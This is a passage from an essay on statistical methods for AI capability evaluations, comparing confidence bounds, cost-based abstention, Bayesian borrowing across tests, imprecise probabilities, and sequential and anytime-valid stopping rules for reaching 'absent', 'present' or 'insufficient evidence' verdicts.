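The correction seems right if a developer removes safeguards one capability at a time, because the public is exposed to all ten verdicts and what matters to them is the chance that at least one removal is a mistake. Some statisticians think no correction is necessary here. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that running more tests makes it more likely that at least one result is wrong, but does not make any particular result more likely to be wrong. That is correct, and a company that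 only wants to know about hacking can rely on the hacking verdict however many other capabilities the evaluator tested.

Now suppose the developer will release the model only if all ten capabilities are absent, and the evaluator makes just that one claim. If a capability is present, the evaluator can make the claim wrongly only if its own test fails to detect it, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The other nine tests can't raise that chance, because a success on any of them can only prevent the claim. So 299 clean trials per capability are enough, with no correction for running ten tests.

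Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. It goes back to a 1982 paper by Roger Berger, which *Familial inference* (2022) summarises. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) gives the same reason for leaving out the correction, that the researcher has only a "single opportunity" to make the error. The test is often much stricter than it needs to be. If two capabilities are exactly at the threshold and the tests are independent, the error occurs only when both tests are wrong, and *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that the chance of this is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

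The single claim has a different drawback, low power. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper about how companies test changes to their products, shows that a rule of this kind needs no adjustment for false positives but does need one for power. A model with a true rate of 0.2% on all ten tasks has a 55% chance of a clean run on each, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of a clean run on all of them. To give this model a better than 80% chance of clearing all ten, our evaluator needs 1,049 trials per capability and has to allow up to five successes on each. The single claim can therefore need about twice as many trials as the 528 for separate claims, even though it needs no correction for false positives.

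An evaluator who wants to say that at least one of the ten capabilities is present does need to correct for multiple tests, because each test is another chance for a false alarm.

The same logic is useful when an evaluator tests one capability in several ways. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) considers researchers who have several methods of answering the same question and do not know which is valid. If they draw a conclusion only when every method supports it, their error rate stays at 5% or less as long as at least one method is valid. An evaluator could likewise test hacking with three sets of tools and say "absent" only after 299 clean trials with each. The 5% limit would then hold if at least one set brought out the model's full ability, even if the evaluator did not know which, but it would not be guaranteed if all three were poor.

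### Setting the standard from the cost of each mistake

The confidence-bound rule uses the same 5% limit whether a mistake would be a nuisance or a catastrophe. An alternative rule could start from how bad each mistake would be. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out such a rule for machines that read printed characters and may decline to read unclear ones (his 1970 paper appears in Ashok Agrawala's 1977 collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). Chow's version treats all mistakes as equally bad. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives a more general form that suits dangerous capabilities better.

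Let q be the probability that the capability is present, given everything the evaluator knows. Let M be the cost of missing a capability that is present, F the cost of a false alarm, and c the cost of abstaining. A correct verdict costs nothing. The average cost of each answer is then:

- "absent": qM
- "present": (1 − q)F
- "insufficient evidence": c

The evaluator should choose the answer with the lowest average loss. "Absent" is better than abstaining when qM < c, that is, when q < c/M. "Present" is better than abstaining when (1 − q)F < c, that is, when q > 1 − c/F. Between these two limits, the evaluator should abstain.

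Suppose a miss carries a loss of 100, a false alarm a loss of 10 and abstaining a loss of 2. If q is the probability that the property is present, the evaluator should say "absent" when q is below 2%, "present" when q is above 80%, and "insufficient evidence" anywhere in between. "Absent" takes much stronger evidence than "present" because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Abstaining is never the best answer if the loss assigned to it is too high. An evaluator who has to answer yes or no faces the highest expected loss when the two answers are equally bad, which happens when qM = (1 − q)F, or q = F/(M + F). The expected loss of either answer is then MF/(M + F). In the example, this is about 9.1, at a probability of about 9%. If the loss from abstaining is above 9.1, the evaluator always does better by giving the answer with the lower expected loss. In Chow's original version,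 where both mistakes have a loss of 1, the limit is one half.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the evaluator needs to know only which side of each limit the probability q is on, not its exact value. In our example, two evaluators who put q at 10% and 60% disagree a lot about the model, but both should abstain.

This rule can require more or less testing than the confidence bound, depending on what the evaluator believed at the start. Suppose the model either never succeeds or succeeds 1% of the time, and the evaluator considers these equally likely. After 20 failures, the probability of the 1% rate is still 45%. Bringing it below 2% takes 388 failures, compared with 299 for the confidence bound. An evaluator who initially gives the 1% rate a probability of 10% instead of 50% needs only 169.

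Kaur also derives a minimum of evidence from the harm each error would do, but for the simpler choice between releasing a model and delaying it. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator starts at even odds, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. Distinguishing a 0.5% rate of harmful output from a 1% rate this strongly takes 915 clean trials, and distinguishing 0.05% from 0.1% takes 9,204.

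The cost of abstaining is the hardest of the three to estimate. Hu notes that the costs of errors may be clear from the application, but that the costs of rejecting a case are generally unknown. For a capability verdict, the cost of abstaining depends on what the developer does next. If the developer treats every open verdict as a "present", abstaining on a harmless model leads to the same unneeded safeguards as a false alarm. If the developer releases the model anyway, abstaining on a dangerous model is as bad as missing the capability. A fixed cost of 2 makes sense only if an open verdict leads to an intermediate response, such as a short delay for more testing.

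### Value judgements in statistical form

Critics can fairly say that none of the important numbers here come from statistics. Someone has to decide that a 1% success rate is tolerable, or that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and different choices give different verdicts. If the tolerated rate is 2% instead of 1%, 149 clean trials are enough for "absent". If the penalty for a miss is 1,000 instead of 100, the evaluator has to get the probability below 0.2% instead of 2%. For a weapon that could kill millions of people, a defensible penalty might be so high that no feasible test could support "absent". Yet a reader who sees "absent, with 95% confidence" may think that scientists have found the model safe, when the result also depends on a number that somebody at the company picked. Hu makes a similar complaint about classifiers that depend on such penalties, which he considers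 a source of subjectivity.

Supporters of the third verdict can reply that people who answer yes or no make the same judgements without stating them. An evaluator who calls the hacking capability absent after 20 failed attempts is either tolerating a success rate of almost 14%, at 95% confidence, or settling for 64% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and still calls it safe is acting as if a miss were less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would defend these numbers for a serious attack, but an evaluator who only says "absent" doesn't have to.

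Izbicki and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary research. Scientists who calculate how large a study should be already have to decide what size of effect matters, so choosing a margin for "no practical effect" takes little extra work. Izbicki and colleagues also suggest ways to choose the margin, such as relating it to a better-understood quantity or using earlier studies whose conclusions people already accept. An AI evaluator could relate the tolerated rate to the number of tries an attacker gets, or take it from the success rate of an older model that people have used widely without serious harm.

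I find this reply a convincing defence of writing the numbers down, but it does not settle who should choose them. A developer that picks a lenient tolerated rate gets a verdict that looks more scientific than a plain "no" but may be no better. Outsiders can object to the number only if they see it, and their objection carries more weight before the results are in. Kaur wants evaluators to register their decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment, and to publish the costs and starting odds behind the evidence they required. There is also a good case for letting a government body set the tolerated rate for the most dangerous capabilities, since most of the people who would suffer from a false "absent" have no say in how a company runs its tests.

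## The case for reporting probabilities that borrow from other tests

Under the confidence-bound rule, the verdict on each test depends only on the model's own trials in that test. Suppose the tolerated rate is 10% and a model fails ten times in a row. Because a verdict of "absent" requires 29 straight failures, the evaluator has to withhold a verdict, even if the same model has failed dozens of similar tasks or every earlier model failed this one.

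People who favour reporting probabilities think this wastes good evidence. They would combine the ten failures with whatever else the evaluator knows, and report something like "a 5% chance that the success rate is above 10%". Whoever decides on the release can then judge whether 5% is low enough.

Borrowing from other tests is most attractive when trials are expensive. In *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out that the computing for a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. They expect that evaluators will increasingly have fewer than 20 results to work with.

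### Rudner and Jeffrey on who sets the threshold

Two philosophers of science, Richard Rudner and Richard Jeffrey, disagreed about this division of labour in the 1950s. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't avoid judgements about what is good or bad. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

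Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a pet monkey both want to know whether the batch is safe, but the doctor needs to be surer. A single verdict can't suit both. If it used the doctor's standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for a monkey. Given a probability, each can make their own decision.

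A single verdict on a model's capabilities may not suit every decision that relies on it. Suppose an evaluator reports a 4.7% chance that a model's hacking ability is above the tolerated level. A developer that considers a missed danger ten times as bad as a false alarm can do without safeguards at that probability, but one that considers it 99 times as bad needs them. The same developer might also be stricter about a public release than about giving access to a small group of vetted security researchers.

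Rudner considered this move in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the strongest against his own view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. Most philosophers in the later debate have thought that Rudner's side can answer Jeffrey, but Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that the leading defenders of Rudner's side have failed to do so.

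For AI evaluators, Jeffrey seems right that a probability is useful to more people than a verdict. Rudner's objection still matters in practice, because someone has to decide which other tests to draw on and how much weight to give them. Those choices can greatly change the reported probability.

### How an estimate borrows from other tests

The simplest way to borrow is with a beta-binomial model. The evaluator describes what they know before the test with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads probability over the possible success rates from 0 to 100%. Its average is a/(a + b). The sum a + b measures how strong the prior is, roughly as if the evaluator had already seen that many trials. After s successes in n attempts, the updated distribution is:

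Beta(a + s, b + n − s), with an average of (a + s)/(a + b + n)

In empirical Bayes, the evaluator estimates a and b from related data instead of choosing them by judgement. Suppose the model's success rates on many related tasks average 5%, with a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points after the evaluator has subtracted the part due to sampling error. If m is the average and v is the variance (the square of the standard deviation), then:

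a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1

With m = 0.05 and v = 0.00226, a + b is 20. Since a/(a + b) has to be 5%, the prior is Beta(1, 19).

Now the model fails all ten attempts at the new task. The updated distribution is Beta(1, 29), and the chance that the success rate is above 10% is 0.9^29, or 4.7%. An evaluator who ignored the related tasks might start from a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), in which every success rate is equally likely. The same ten failures would then leave a 31% chance that the rate is above 10%.

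If the evaluator says "absent" when the chance is below 5%, that verdict depends on the related tasks, which had already lowered the chance to 14% before the model's first attempt. With a flat prior, the evaluator would need 28 failures in a row instead of ten, so the related tasks have replaced 18 trials.

Borrowing can also take away a "present" verdict. Suppose the model succeeds three times in ten. The raw success rate is 30%, but the updated estimate is (1 + 3)/(20 + 10), or 13.3%. This is a weighted average, with a weight of one third on the 30% from the new test and two thirds on the 5% from the related tasks. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. The chance that the true rate is above 10% is now 67%, compared with 98% from a flat prior. An evaluator who says "present" at 95% would do so with the flat prior and not with the other. (The confidence-bound rule would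 also withhold a verdict here, though narrowly, since a model with a true rate of 10% gets three or more successes about 7% of the time.)

The amount of shrinkage depends on how much the related rates vary. If their standard deviation were 10 points instead of 4.8, the related tasks would be weaker evidence about the new one, and the estimate after three successes would be 23%. If it were 2 points, the estimate would be only 7%.

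### Partial pooling in HiBayES

An evaluator with results from several tests could analyse each one separately or combine them all as if they were one big test. Partial pooling falls between these two options. The evaluator estimates each test's success rate and the distribution of rates across tests together, so the fewer results a test has, the more its estimate borrows from the others. Unlike the simple version of empirical Bayes above, this approach also accounts for uncertainty in the average and spread of those rates.

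HiBayES is the AI Security Institute's software for making estimates that borrow from other tests. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues assume that each model has an overall level of ability, that its ability in a domain such as coding or reasoning varies around that level, and that its ability on a benchmark varies around its ability in that domain. A low score on one reasoning test therefore lowers the estimate for another.

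HiBayES also reports results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model got about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right. An average over all the answers would be about 78%, mostly because there were so many more reasoning questions. HiBayES instead puts the model's overall performance midway between the two domains.

Luettgau and colleagues criticize safety thresholds that depend on a single score. If the threshold is 25%, they ask, is a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky? They want evaluators to report a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, and compare it with the threshold.

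Luettgau and colleagues use the same intervals to compare two models. If the intervals don't overlap, they conclude that the models differ, and if the intervals overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If one interval lies entirely inside the other, they conclude that the models perform equally well. This last step looks unsafe because a model with only a few results has a very wide interval, which could easily contain another model's narrow one. The evaluator could then declare two models equal just because one of them had barely been tested.

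Their test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, used 165 tasks, with ten attempts per task for each model and setting. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate therefore fitted the data better than one that did not, and ten attempts at one task are little evidence of how a model will do on the next. When evaluators test for a dangerous capability such as hacking, ten failures at one task are much weaker evidence about the capability in general than one failure at each of ten different tasks.

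*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison of four methods, found that this kind of model gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, the model's estimates of how much reasoning helped moved a quarter as much as those from a method that resampled groups of related results. According to the paper, few AI evaluators use such models yet.

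Other researchers would rather report nothing than rely on a statistical model when there are so few data. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives no statistics for fewer than 15 results, so it would not analyse the ten attempts above.

### Error bars on small tests

The usual way of calculating error bars fails on small tests. It adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed success rate, p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of attempts. If the model never succeeds, p is zero and so is the standard error. For the model that failed a hacking task 20 times, this method gives a success rate of 0% with no margin of error.

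In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often these error bars miss the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the method when there are many trials.) They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often with fewer questions.

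Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a flat prior or the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula. Both worked well in their simulations of simple tests. For more complicated tests, such as those with groups of related questions, they found Bayesian methods the most reliable.

This supports Bayesian calculation but gives little support to borrowing from other tests. With a flat prior, the 20 hacking failures give an upper limit of 13.3%, almost the same as the 13.9% from the confidence-bound rule. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors so that only the test results determine the error bars. They accept that a more informative prior can narrow the bars, but warn that the information behind it is usually missing or unreliable, and that an arbitrary choice can bias the result.

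### The unusual model

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average. If true success rates follow the Beta(1, 19) distribution, the raw success rate in ten attempts is typically off by about 6.7 percentage points, and the shrunken estimate by about 3.9. But a safety evaluator is mainly looking for the rare model that is much more dangerous than the others, and shrinkage badly underestimates that model's success rate.

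Suppose the new model's true success rate is 30%. The prior gives a rate that high or higher a probability of only about 1 in 900. After ten attempts, the evaluator's estimate will average 13%. The evaluator needs at least six successes to be 95% confident that the rate is above 10%, and the model succeeds that often in only 5% of such tests. With a flat prior, the evaluator needs at least three successes, which occur in 62% of tests.

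The prior also makes a false "absent" more likely for models near the threshold. A model with a true rate of 10% fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and the evaluator would then call the capability absent. The 4.7% figure is lower because it averages over all the cases the prior describes, most of which have much lower rates. The confidence-bound rule keeps the chance of a false "absent" at 5% or less whatever the prior, but using the prior gives no such protection to someone worried about this particular model.

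Borrowing also assumes that, before the test, the evaluator has no reason to expect the new rate to be higher or lower than the others. That is often false for a new AI model, because developers build each model to be better than the last. If three successive models succeeded 1%, 2% and 4% of the time, their average is 2.3%, but if the trend continues, the next will succeed about 8% of the time. An evaluator can include the trend in the prior, as METR did to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the trend may not continue.

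Better tools can make old results misleading even for the same model, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo and buffer overflows. A prior based on the earlier tests, which were wrong, would have pulled the new estimate down. If all the related tests share a flaw like this, their agreement will produce a strong but mistaken prior.

Deciding which tests are related is also hard. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for evaluating language models, allows evaluators to reuse earlier evidence "when justified", but justifying the reuse is difficult. A developer that wants an "absent" verdict could choose related tasks on which its models do badly.

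In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) leave part of this choice to software, which groups prompts with similar wording and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. On tests of attacks against two small language models, this reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4–73%. They also found that standard methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping by wording is sensible for near-copies of the same attack, but two hacking tasks with similar wording can differ greatly in difficulty.

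### Heavier tails and several priors

Defenders of borrowing can use a prior with heavier tails, which gives more probability to extreme values. For example, the evaluator could give 90% of the weight to Beta(1, 19) and 10% to a flat prior, in case the new model is nothing like the others. Each cell in this table gives the estimated success rate, followed by the chance that the true rate is above 10%.

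| Prior | 0 successes in 10 | 3 successes in 10 | 6 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8%; 31% | 33%; 98% | 58%; over 99% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 3%; 4.7% | 13%; 67% | 23%; 98% |
| 90/10 mixture | 3%; 5.1% | 19%; 76% | 57%; over 99% |

The mixture works well when the result is very surprising. After six successes, it gives an estimate of 57%, close to the raw rate of 60%, whereas Beta(1, 19) gives 23%. The mixture helps less when the result is only moderately surprising. The model with a true rate of 30% now needs five successes instead of six for a "present" verdict, which raises its chance of getting that verdict from 5% to only 15%.

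Evaluators can also report the result under several priors, as the table does, so that readers can use the second row if they trust the related tests and the first if they don't. Luettgau and colleagues argue that having to state a prior is an advantage, because other people can then criticise it. This answers the worry about hidden assumptions well, provided the evaluator publishes the sceptical rows as well as the convenient one. NIST, the US standards agency, found a similar trade-off in statistical models related to HiBayES. These models estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods but depend on more assumptions, only some of which the evaluator can check.

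### Reporting a range of probabilities

If several priors are reasonable, the evaluator can use all of them and report the range of answers they produce. This approach is called imprecise probability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a method called HIP-LLM.

They illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten. Someone who starts from Beta(2, 2) estimates a 36% chance of heads. Someone who allows both a and b to be anything from 1 to 3 gets a range instead, from 4/14 to 6/14, or about 29% to 43%. (The paper gives 31% to 38%, which appears to be a mistake.)

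HIP-LLM combines such ranges with partial pooling. The evaluator sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and divides those into subdomains, such as programming languages. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for other subdomains only within the same domain. For each domain, the evaluator gives ranges for the expected success rate and for how closely the subdomains resemble each other. The method produces upper and lower limits for each subdomain, each domain and the model as a whole.

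Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also calculate the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. For dangerous capabilities, the useful equivalent is the chance that an attacker fails on every try. After ten failed attempts, with the Beta(1, 19) prior, the chance that 100 further attempts all fail is 29/(29 + 100), or 22%. The attacker therefore has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in those 100 attempts, even though the evaluator is more than 95% sure that the success rate is below 10%. This is a strong reason to report more than a single probability about a single threshold.

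Their calculation assumes that each task starts afresh and that outcomes are independent. They say it does not apply to agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools, which rules out many realistic hacking tests. The evaluator still has to decide which domains to separate and how wide to make each range.

A range of probabilities can show that the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the evaluator is willing to consider every prior from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1, 19). After ten failures in ten attempts, the chance that the success rate is above 10% is anywhere from 4.7% to 31%, depending on the prior. Only some of these values fall below the 5% limit for "absent", so the evaluator should withhold the verdict. After three successes in ten attempts, the range is 67% to 98%, and the evaluator should again withhold it. After six successes, every prior gives at least 98%, so the evaluator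 can say "present" without deciding which prior is right.

But this caution cancels most of the reduction in testing that the evaluator hoped to get by borrowing. For every prior in the set to support "absent", the model has to fail 28 times in a row, only one fewer than under the confidence-bound rule. If the evaluator can defend leaving out every prior weaker than Beta(1, 10), 19 failures are enough. Ten are enough only if the evaluator relies on Beta(1, 19) alone.

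## The case for testing until the evidence decides

An evaluator who does not want to rely on a single prior can often run the model again. After ten failures in ten attempts, 19 more failures would rule out a 10% success rate without evidence from related tests. On this view, "insufficient evidence" usually means that the evaluator has not finished testing. The evaluator should decide before the first trial which results would justify "absent" and which would justify "present", then keep testing until the results justify one of these verdicts. "Insufficient evidence" becomes the final verdict only if money, time or tasks run out first.

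The main advantage of testing until the evidence decides is that easy cases end early. A fixed test has to be long enough for a model near the threshold, so it wastes trials on models far from it. If a model succeeds in nine of its first ten attempts at a hacking task, evaluators don't need another 289 attempts to conclude that it has the capability. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language model tests, warns that the savings depend on difficulty and that stopping early requires a valid stopping rule.

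### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

The usual 5% limit on errors holds only if the evaluator sets the test's length in advance. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly the tolerated 1%. Extending the test from 299 trials to 473 after one success raises the chance of a false "absent" verdict from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer can also ask for extensions to 628 trials after two successes and 773 after three, the chance rises to 10.7%.

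Without a limit on extensions, the problem gets much worse. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a researcher who checks an ordinary p-value after every result, and never gives up, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. (A p-value is the chance of results at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true.)

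Since the 1940s, statisticians have complained about researchers who check whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. One of them called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) mentions an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this. A psychologist who led a famous study on "power posing" later disowned its conclusion, partly because her team had done the same. She wrote that at the time it had seemed like a way to save money.

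An AI developer has the same excuse and a stronger motive. The remedy is to start with a rule that allows for repeated checking.

### Wald's sequential test

The standard rule came out of military research. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces it to a problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis faced at the US government's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald solved it. His 1945 paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a plan in which the investigator chooses an acceptable risk for each wrong decision, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

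Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two success rates, a low one that should lead to "absent" and a high one that should lead to "present". After each trial, the evaluator calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at the high rate than at the low one. With s successes and f failures, this likelihood ratio is:

L = (high/low)^s × ((1 − high)/(1 − low))^f

If a is the accepted chance of a false "present" and b the accepted chance of a false "absent", the evaluator says "present" when L reaches (1 − b)/a and "absent" when L falls to b/(1 − a). The evaluator keeps testing while L is between these two values.

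If the high rate is 10%, the low rate is 1%, and the chance of each error is 5%, the boundaries are 19 (0.95/0.05) and 1/19 (0.05/0.95). Each success multiplies the ratio by 10, and each failure multiplies it by 0.909 (0.90/0.99). The ratio starts at 1, so 31 straight failures bring it below 1/19, and two successes in the first 19 trials bring it above 19. The table shows what the evaluator needs for either verdict after different numbers of successes.

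| Successes so far | "Absent" if there are no more by trial | "Present" if the latest came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | – |
| 1 | 57 | – |
| 2 | 82 | 19 |
| 3 | 107 | 44 |
| 4 | 132 | 69 |

If the model's true rate is 1%, the sequential test takes an average of about 37 trials by Wald's approximation, or about 40 by exact calculation. A fixed test of equal reliability takes 61 trials, and the evaluator says "absent" if two or fewer trials succeed. About 73% of the sequential tests end at trial 31, and about 7% run longer than the fixed test. If the true rate is 10%, the sequential test takes about 24 trials on average. QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules*, an online lecture, cites a 1948 proof by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at both of the chosen rates.

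The boundaries limit the risk of a false "present", however often the evaluator checks the results. Every series of results that ends in "present" is at least 19 times as likely from a model with a 10% rate as from one with a 1% rate. The total chance of "present" is therefore at least 19 times as high for the 10% model. Since that chance cannot exceed 100%, the chance for the 1% model cannot exceed about 5%.

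The budget may still run out. Suppose the evaluator can afford 40 trials and the model succeeds once. The ratio is 10 × 0.909^39, or 0.24, so the results are about four times as likely at 1% as at 10%. That is some evidence for "absent", but it is far short of the factor of 19 the evaluator required, so the right verdict is "insufficient evidence". The evaluator can also report that another 17 straight failures would be enough for "absent", and that a model with a 1% rate has an 84% chance of producing them.

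Wald's test is less helpful for a model whose rate falls between the two chosen rates. A model with a 4% rate gets "absent" about 55% of the time and "present" about 45%, after an average of about 50 trials. The evaluator accepted this by choosing 1% and 10%, since the test limits errors only at those rates and beyond them. But a reader who sees "absent" may not realise that another run could easily have ended in "present". Moving the two rates closer together reduces the problem but requires many more trials. To distinguish 2% from 1%, the test needs at least 291 straight failures to return "absent", and about 850 trials on average if the true rate is 1%.

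A lower threshold also makes the test longer. With rates of 1% and 0.1%, Wald's test requires at least 326 failures for a verdict of "absent", slightly more than the 299 required by a fixed test that allows no successes. But a fixed test that clears the 0.1% model as reliably as Wald's requires 628 trials, while Wald's takes a little over 400 on average.

### Stopping at any moment

Wald's test assumes that the evaluator follows the plan. In practice, a developer may bring forward a launch, or an institute may find money for another week of testing. Anytime-valid methods keep their error limits regardless of why testing stops or continues.

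Ramdas and colleagues explain these methods in terms of gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a model succeeds at least 10% of the time. Each failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each success cuts it to a tenth. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. Someone who makes only fair or losing bets, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So if the evaluator rejects the claim when the gambler reaches $20, the chance of rejecting a true claim is at most 5%.

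Statisticians call the gambler's winnings an e-value. In the bet above, the e-value is the reciprocal of Wald's likelihood ratio, and it takes 32 straight failures to reach $20. After the 20 hacking failures, the gambler would have $6.73. The evaluator can publish that figure, stop for a month, and continue from $6.73 when more funding arrives.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to every possible success rate at once. The evaluator imagines a separate gambler betting against each rate and discards the rates whose gamblers have reached $20. With 95% probability, the remaining range contains the true rate throughout the test. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only for a single test length chosen in advance.

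This freedom usually requires extra trials, and the number depends on how well the gambler bets. To rule out a 1% rate, a gambler who bets on a true rate of 0.1% needs 332 straight failures. One who has no idea of the true rate and spreads the money evenly over all possible rates needs 984. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, give an example in which a fixed test had 90% power and a typical e-value method had only 44%. They write that such methods often need nearly twice as many observations to match a fixed test.

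Holmes and Walker's own method had 91% power in the same example, with a maximum sample about 2% larger than the fixed test's. At each point, the researcher assumes the hypothesis is true for all the remaining data and calculates the chance that the planned fixed test would still end by rejecting it. The researcher stops once that chance is high enough. Holmes and Walker applied the method to a trial of aspirin for stroke with 19,397 patients, where it would have reached the trial's conclusion after 7 months of a 15-month record.

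It would do little for an evaluator whose test allows no successes, because one late success can still change the result. In a 59-trial test with a tolerated success rate of 5%, a model that succeeds at exactly that rate and has failed the first 50 trials still has a 37% chance of at least one success in the last nine.

### Searching for weaknesses and stopping early

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences for a model's score on a fixed set of questions and use older models' results to choose which question to ask next. On some datasets, choosing questions at random worked better than their more sophisticated rules. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes how to choose which grades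 a person should check when other language models grade the test, while keeping the final confidence range valid.

Zhou and colleagues study a process closer to that of safety evaluators, in which an auditor looks for a model's weak points and uses each result to decide where to look next. They define a failure mode as a common enough kind of input on which the model scores below a set threshold. One e-value measures the evidence that a failure mode exists, and another measures the evidence that this particular auditor would not find one. The auditor stops when either e-value reaches 20, or reports an inconclusive result if neither does.

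One test of the method used a system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditing software did not know the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on those with low accuracy. In a separate simulation, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could sometimes prove it with 15 to 25 observations.

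With this method, an auditor can report a failure mode as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably give an early pass. To pass a model, the auditor has to set a search budget in advance and finish it, because the model might fail in the next place they look. An evaluator who is still searching for the prompts and tools that work best can therefore report early that a dangerous capability is present, but not that it is absent. Even after the budget runs out, a pass is reliable only if the auditor searched well. In the simulation, auditors with weak strategies often passed systems that had a failure mode.

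### Stopping when the estimate is precise

An evaluator can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, even if it leaves a yes-or-no question unanswered. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from stopping because the score is clearly above or below a threshold, or because a useful result has become unlikely. They check results at planned intervals, using a stricter standard at each check to allow for repeated checking. On a leaderboard of 206 models that handle images and text, stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 percentage points cut testing by 80%.

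In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published optstop, software for deciding when to stop testing a model (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). It uses partial pooling to estimate the model's score and stops when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, by default 5 percentage points. It can stop repeating a single question or end the test of a model on a whole task. It can also end the test if the interval is still wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

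Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, with low, medium and high scores on each of three kinds of grading. Each setting had about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. He ran every test to the end and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The savings were smallest for middling scores and largest when the grades were continuous instead of pass or fail.

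Pilditch recognises that stopping early is risky when successes are rare. A run of failures quickly narrows the interval near zero, so optstop might stop before the first success. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. The main experiment did not trigger this safeguard, because even the weakest model scored about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately, but the main reported savings come from tests in which success was much more common than it might be for a dangerous capability.

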